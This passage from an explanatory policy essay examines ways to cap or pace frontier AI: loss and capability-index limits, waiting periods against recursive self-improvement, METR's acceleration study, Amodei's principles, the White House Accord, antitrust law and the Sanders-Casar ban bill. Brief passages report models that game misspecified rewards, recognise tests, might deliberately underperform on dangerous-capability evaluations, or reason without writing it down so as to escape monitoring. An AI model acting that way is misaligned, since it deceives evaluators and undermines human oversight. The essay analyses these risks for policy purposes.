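Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards the more dangerous approach of applying much heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller base model. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its developers intended.

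Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four recent Claude models that went through the same later training, in which lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Scores fell as the base model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Four models from one company are also too few to settle the matter.

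Stronger base models carry a risk too, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Pachocki's proposal is partly a response to this. Kaplan accepts that it happens, but replies that the models developers use as monitors can grow stronger along with the models they monitor. He thinks it is more dangerous to limit pretraining without also limiting reinforcement learning.

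### Comparing one laboratory with another

A limit that applies to all developers needs a common scale, but log-perplexity depends on each developer's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. If one company's tokeniser splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens and another's splits it into 200, a log-perplexity of 0.80 for the first model and 1.00 for the second gives the same total error of 200. The models predict the code equally well, but their scores differ by nearly as much as those of GPT-3.5 and the model that solved the mathematics problems.

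Dividing the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes this difference:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models in the example score about 0.29 bits per byte. The correction may matter even within one company. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not account for the change.

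Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison between different companies' models is possible. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, described that access as a special case and said laboratories would probably need to use bits per byte and different test sets in future.

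Choosing the text to test on is harder than converting the units. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to reporting one perplexity for a whole test set, because any such set mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark, *Paloma*, covers 546 domains separately. OpenAI's codebase is narrower, and Pachocki acknowledges that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A regulator that tested only on code might likewise underrate a model trained mainly on biology.

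### When developers want a worse score

Developers normally try to make their models look good, but a cap would give them a reason to make those models look worse. They could easily raise the measured pretraining loss without necessarily weakening the final product. Kaplan gives several examples. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule can leave the loss higher. They can add other training goals beside next-token prediction, or let the format of their training data differ from the test's. They can also move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement.

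This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in its value. It doesn't require fraud. An engineer with two equally good ways to train a model would choose the one with the higher reported loss, and an auditor would struggle to object because both are legitimate.

Kaplan argues that composite capability scores are harder for a developer to lower on purpose. Customers pay for the abilities those scores measure, so the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. The argument is weaker for models that a company doesn't release, because no customer can contradict a low score. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Outside evaluators would need access to internal models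 to check a company's figures.

### Caps set by a capability index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* grew out of the scale that Ho and colleagues built to measure algorithmic progress. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who had sat different tests. In a common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, explains a method for estimating a model's capability from its benchmark results. The method uses the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program looks for the values that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because every model and benchmark is on the same scale, the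 method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the tests.

A legislature could forbid models above a given score, but the score estimates are imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 has a score of 126.2, with a range from 120.8 to 130.1. Under a cap of 130, its developer could argue that the model was legal because its score was well below the cap, while a cautious regulator could argue that it might be over the limit because the range extends past 130. The legislature would have to decide how the law treats a model whose range crosses the cap.

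It would also have to name an official version of the index. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes. Test conditions also matter. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic ran the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available one, which may have favoured Claude.

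Saturation is a more basic difficulty. Once models can solve nearly everything in a test, their scores are a poor measure of how much better they have become. In the formula, the expected score rises from 50% to 73% when a(C − D) goes from 0 to 1, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% when it goes from 4 to 5. A few badly written questions could hide the second difference.

METR estimates how long a programming task an AI model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Early in 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to measure". Harder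 tasks would help, but a cap based on them would need a steady supply of new ones. The uncertainty is also greatest for the strongest models, which are the ones a cap is meant to limit.

Benchmarks can also overstate what a model can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's tasks and the Epoch index with records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. If he is right, a cap based on the Epoch index could stop models that are less powerful in practice than their scores suggest.

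### Tests for particular dangers

A regulator could instead forbid models with specific dangerous abilities, leaving developers free to improve everything else. Some companies name such abilities in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10% succeeded without the model and 30% with it, the model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. The regulator could set a maximum for this increase.

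Such a result is much closer to actual harm than a loss of 0.76 or an index score of 150. But researchers can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of, and Pachocki wants a general measure because he expects abilities that nobody is testing for yet. The tests may not be ready either. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role they had in safety commitments.

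Models can also recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did. In a test of dangerous ability, a model that recognised the stakes could deliberately do badly, and the developer might see no reason to test it harder. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the problem grows with capability, because a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next.

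OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a tester is looking for, and found that they obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests measured good behaviour, not dangerous ability, but the results suggest that test awareness can distort a score in either direction without making it worthless. This distortion may be less of a problem for ranking models than for judging them against a fixed pass mark, which a cap requires.

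### When each measurement becomes available

The measures also differ in how early a regulator can use them.

| Measure | Earliest reading | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plan | Better algorithms |
| Log-perplexity | During pretraining, with a final value when pretraining ends | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | Provisional scores during reinforcement learning, a final score afterwards | Abilities that no benchmark covers |
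| Tests for specific dangers | Provisional results during reinforcement learning, full trials afterwards | Dangers nobody has named, and models that hold back |

Loss has the advantage that developers can forecast it from smaller training runs, check it during pretraining and stop before they begin reinforcement learning. A final capability score is available only after training, when the model already exists. A developer could test unfinished versions at intervals, but a model that passes halfway through reinforcement learning may exceed the limit by the end. Trials with human volunteers are also too slow to repeat every few days.

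Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, these include a capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors based at the companies. The rule's drafters would still have to decide what happens when the measures disagree. With a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145, GPT-4.5 would have broken only the loss limit and o3 only the index limit. A rule that blocked models for breaking either limit would have stopped both models, while a rule that blocked them only for breaking both limits would have stopped neither.

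## Waiting periods and limits on AI that builds AI

A cap can also limit how fast capability rises without setting a maximum level. Supporters of such caps want people to have time to study each new model before it helps build the next one, so they mainly target recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company came to use AI to build AI. Employees first wrote their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors, and from 2025 used coding agents that wrote and edited whole files. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last stage would be full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei says that no current model can do this but that one may be able to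 in the near future. If each better model speeds up research on the next, each generation could arrive more quickly than the one before, and people would have less and less time to check it.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not about particularly sensitive topics, according to extracts thezvi published in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards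 Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

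The result depends partly on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times acceleration Anthropic had reported earlier because it includes these newer models. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast. Most of that help came from models assisting human researchers, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

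Employees gave a much higher figure for their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

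The estimate of a doubling could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

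Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement in full. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free usage and access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.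 METR also found that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration then under way.

These uncertainties would make it hard to write a law that limited the growth rate itself. Suppose the law allowed a developer to improve its models at most 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025. METR's estimate of 1.9 is over the limit, but the confidence interval reaches down to 1.5, so Anthropic could argue that it had complied. The estimate also took 11 weeks to produce and described progress that had already happened. Requiring a fixed delay between generations would be simpler, because inspectors could check the date a model finished training and the records of who used it afterwards.

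### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's position became stricter during 2026. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators must approve before they fly. He wanted independent testers to examine large models for four dangers, including the automation of AI research, and wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment. He thought it too early for anything more aggressive. In September, in his first essay on pacing, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

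His second pacing essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Amodei names five principles, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
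2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or private testers with government approval, would examine the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its internal use or further training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to that of an employee.
4. **Speed limits.** After a large advance in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
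5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they did not, the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

Only the speed limit directly restricts the pace. The powers to block training would act as caps on any company that failed the tests, and they go well beyond the power over deployment that Amodei asked for in June.

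Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. He presents it as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but it would also affect the partial kind that companies already practise. A researcher who uses a new model as an assistant is using it to improve the next generation of models, even if people still make all the important decisions.

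Anthropic, which has also put off pretraining its next model, is testing a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, provided the company has found the model safe to use internally. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one company waited 90 days, it could therefore lose most of its lead.

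The exemption makes sense because the delay is meant to give safety researchers time with the new model. But safety work and capability work overlap. A model that repairs a faulty reinforcement learning task may stop its successor from learning to cheat, and may also make the successor better at the task. Someone would have to classify such work, and the embedded evaluators could do so better than an agency reading reports afterwards.

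### How much a wait would slow progress

The effect of a wait depends on how long a company takes to build each generation. If that takes T days and the law adds a wait of W days, then:

new pace ÷ old pace = T ÷ (T + W)

With a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, a developer with a 120-day cycle would need 195 days per cycle, so its pace would fall to 120 ÷ 195, or about 62%, of its original pace. A developer with a 30-day cycle would need 105 days, and its pace would fall to about 29%. A year's progress would take 19.5 months in the first case and 42 in the second. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the pace would fall to about 90% for the 120-day cycle and 68% for the 30-day cycle.

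A fixed wait therefore has more effect as AI makes research faster. Even a company that could build a new model overnight would produce only about five generations a year with a 75-day wait. The main attraction of the idea is that it restricts companies fairly little while people still do much of the work, and much more if the feedback loop accelerates sharply.

The calculation assumes that every generation brings the same gain in capability, that companies build their models strictly one after another, and that all work on the next model stops during the wait. The last assumption is unrealistic because the proposal would restrict only the new model, so researchers could keep working on its successor with the help of older models.

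Suppose they work half as fast with older models as with the new one. In the 75-day wait they would do work that would take 37.5 days with the new model, so a 120-day cycle would grow to 157.5 days instead of 195. A 30-day cycle would grow to 60 days, so they would finish the next model before the wait ended.

| Speed of work during a 75-day wait | Pace with a 120-day cycle | Pace with a 30-day cycle |
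|---|---|---|
| No work | 62% | 29% |
| Half speed | 76% | 50% |
| 80% of full speed | 89% | 80% |

The limit of five generations a year also disappears once older models can do the work. Developers would still have to wait 75 days before using each new model to speed up research. This delay would matter most after a big jump in capability, when older models are a poor substitute, and hardly at all after a small one.

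Companies can also develop several models at once. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so work on them may well have overlapped. If the next model is already in training when a waiting period begins, part of that period does not delay the company.

Companies could also find ways around a law in its wording. If the wait applied only after a large advance, a company could split that advance into several small ones. If it applied to every new model, the company would have a reason to train fewer models and make each jump bigger, which would leave people with more to understand at once. Because the waiting period would start at the official end of training, the law would also have to say whether a company could use an unfinished version of a model for research before then.

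### Thresholds for automated research

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress suggest a more selective approach, with thresholds for how far AI has automated AI research. A developer that crossed a threshold would shift resources away from the riskiest lines of work. Other research could continue, and nobody would be slowed down before reaching a threshold. Anthropic has already tried a mild form of this, moving several dozen technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams.

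It is hard to choose what the threshold should measure. At Anthropic in late 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code, employees felt 12 times as productive, and the models were improving about twice as fast. Automation would seem nearly complete if the threshold measured code, but much less advanced if it measured the pace of improvement. Someone would also have to decide which research is riskiest, and people may disagree about that until an experiment's results are in. A waiting period avoids both questions, but it delays harmless research as well as dangerous research.

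### Objections to the plan

Many critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts expect the plan will not stop the most dangerous advances. Casar responded by renewing his call for a ban. One complaint is that the waiting periods are too short. Nobody has shown that people can understand a new frontier model in 60 or 90 days, and a model that recognises tests could take much longer to study. The agency could extend the wait, which partly answers this complaint, but it would need a reason to do so, and the most worrying faults may still be undiscovered on day 90.

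Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the disagreement is mostly about whether such a deal is possible, but otherwise it is about whether developers can make these systems safe at all. Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he believes they can.

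Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models case by case because they think it gives a false impression of safety. Official approval may reassure the public even when the tests behind it are poor. Mowshowitz worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He also says that the evaluators now inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised. Under Amodei's plan, a company that had complied with the rules would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. This would give the company a reason to keep looking for faults after approval, although a lawsuit would come too late if the harm were catastrophic.

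Other opponents think the plan gives the government and the largest companies too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but says nothing about the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that companies that can afford large legal teams would help write the rules and then use them to keep competitors out. Amodei's June essay partly addresses the first complaint, since its proposal would limit the government's blocking power to four named risks and require safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

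Le Pogam's point about competition is stronger against some of the five principles than others. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost money whatever a company's size, so they would burden a newcomer to the frontier most. A waiting period could have the opposite effect if, like Anthropic's own rule, it applied only to models that advance the frontier. The leader would have to wait while companies behind it kept using their best models to catch up.

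## Company promises, statutes and the power to enforce them

Anthropic imposed its 14-day wait on itself and can drop it at any time. Most existing promises to slow down or stop are also voluntary, and the companies that wrote them decide whether they have kept them.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders reminded AI companies of three such promises in a letter. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any frontier model that reached Meta's critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. The same year, OpenAI promised to halt development at a similar threshold until it had strong safeguards.

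In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, less than three years after making it. The usual argument for such a change is that a careful developer who stops alone gives the lead to less careful ones. Since April 2025, OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but it makes these judgements itself. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

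California's SB 53 gives company policies some legal force, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore avoid the penalty for breaking a promise to pause by first removing the promise from its framework.

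Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, about a third of a generation for a developer with a 120-day cycle. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because it had not met safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Such delays are a real disadvantage in a close race, but each company decided for itself how long to wait.

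### The White House Accord

A day after OpenAI's announcement, six companies made a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The accord's name is misleading, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general and the accord does not deal specifically with systems that surpass people.

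According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that a model hacks outside systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent auditor would check it again. A committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

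None of these steps limits what a company may build. An auditor could find that a company monitors its models as it intended, even if the models are dangerous. Elon Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. Its text allows that these steps may later become law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

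### When competitors agree to slow down

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on a capability cap, they could violate the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. For a criminal violation, companies can be fined up to $100 million and individuals can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can also claim three times their losses. Under current federal law, companies could therefore face far heavier penalties for agreeing on a cap than for breaking one.

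A good motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Developers could argue that a shared safety standard helps customers and so improves competition, but the main argument for a cap is that competition in AI has become dangerous, which is very close to the engineers' argument.

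On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. To win, the subscribers would have to prove an actual agreement, since similar behaviour alone is not enough. American law also protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation. That protection would cover much of what the leaders have said, but probably not a private deal to delay their models.

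Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can probably share test methods and incident reports under existing law, but a joint limit on capability would be much riskier. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. However, even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, private plaintiffs such as the subscribers can still sue. Congress could grant an exemption that covers private lawsuits too. It could also impose the cap itself, so that companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement.

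### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest bill before Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). MeriTalk (2026) gives the date as 3 September, but that is when the sponsors announced their plan. A press release that day from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. The sponsors' later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, announces the introduction.

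The sponsors narrowed their definition in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance in most domains to qualify.

The bill has four main categories. The first two and the last come from *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which is based on the bill and its official summary. The third comes from *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason that opposes the bill but quotes its text.

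| Category | Definition | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, by performance | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Permanent ban |
| Superintelligence, by danger | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| System with a "precursor" trait | Shows one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
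| Advanced AI | Trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Immediate pause, then federal charters and approval |

The pause would use the same threshold that in Europe only triggers duties. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system.

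Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The president would nominate the head of the department and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, so either could prolong the pause by doing nothing. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. But a department sympathetic to the industry could end the pause early by writing clear, undemanding rules.

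Under the bill, certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside the companies, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could also forfeit its intellectual property and other assets and lose its authorisation to operate. The heaviest sanction is what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

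Penalties on this scale could deter even the richest developers, for whom an ordinary fine may be another expense. But a government may hesitate to dissolve a company on which millions of customers depend, and it could not easily undo a mistake. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed around the time of its criminal conviction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Federal prosecutors also answer to the president, so an administration that disliked the law could enforce it weakly.

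### Applying the ban to a model that does not exist

If the government charged a company with developing superintelligence on the day it began a training run, prosecutors would have no system to test. They would have to rely on the company's plan, its compute budget and experts who disagree about what the finished model would do.

A finished model would be easier to judge, but the court would still have to decide which humans a model must outperform to count as superintelligent. Suppose experts agree on a list of 100 domains, and the model outperforms the average adult in 80 of them and the best specialist in 30. The model would be illegal only if the law's standard is the average adult rather than the best specialist. The experts would probably not agree on the list either, since what counts as "most domains" depends on how finely human ability is divided.

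The second definition avoids this comparison, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A court would have to infer this from narrower tests, such as tests of how well the model hacks or deceives, and from assumptions about how people would defend themselves.

Vague wording is a particular problem in a criminal law, because the US Constitution requires such laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been applying the clause to an imagined typical version of each crime. The Court did not object to laws that apply a risk standard to what a defendant actually did. By that reasoning, the government would have a better case against a company that had tested a finished model and kept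 it than against one that had only drawn up plans. The requirement of recklessness would also help the government, because a developer whose own staff had warned that the next model would probably cross the line would find it hard to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

Evidence for the precursor traits is easier to find because researchers already study these abilities. They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Some current models may already qualify. The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described existing models as able to automate research and to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, would also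 help a prosecutor.

Read literally, the bill would ban the possession of some models that companies use today, because every chatbot that can deceive a user has a listed trait. Casar has said that nobody is coming for ChatGPT, and Tom's Guide notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. A court might read the list more narrowly, for instance by requiring that the trait could actually lead to superintelligence. Companies would not know in advance how a court would rule, and their executives would risk prison if they guessed wrong.

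Only the limit of 10²⁵ operations clearly applies to a model that nobody has built yet. A judge can see that a planned training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds it without having to define intelligence. But that limit is part of the temporary pause, so the permanent ban depends on the definitions that are hardest to apply.

The department could solve part of the problem through its approvals, because it could refuse a developer's plan without proving that the finished model would be superintelligent. A judge would then review whether the refusal was reasonable and within the department's powers. Congress could also authorize the department to define the key terms through tests and numbers. The statute would need to grant this authority clearly, because federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024.

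Supporters may see some vagueness as useful, because executives who fear prison will stay well away from the danger if nobody knows where it begins. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity", the Los Angeles Times reported. Deterring some harmless research is a small loss to someone who believes that, but a much larger one to someone who expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs and thinks catastrophe unlikely.

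### What Congress could pass

The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They want Democrats to make it a top priority if the party wins both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Neither party has held that many seats in both chambers since the 1960s.

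Trump would almost certainly veto such a bill. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that he signed an executive order in June creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House would keep its method for vetting those models private. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strict the vetting is.

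Some people who want more regulation also reject the ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even of several years, may be necessary. In Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone, though he wrote on 3 September, before the bill's definition was narrowed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

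Several milder bills would be easier to pass. One option is to turn the White House Accord into law, which Trump might find hard to oppose after signing it. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis. The draft also defines independent verification organisations and rules on "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation, according to a summary from Trahan's office. Both measures could create the inspectors and records that a later capability cap would need, though neither would set a cap by itself.

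Republican Senator Josh Hawley has proposed something closer to a cap. His bill, S. 2938, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy, according to the text on congress.wiki. A violator would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. A company that spends tens of billions on computing could pay the minimum and keep its system deployed, although a court could impose more.

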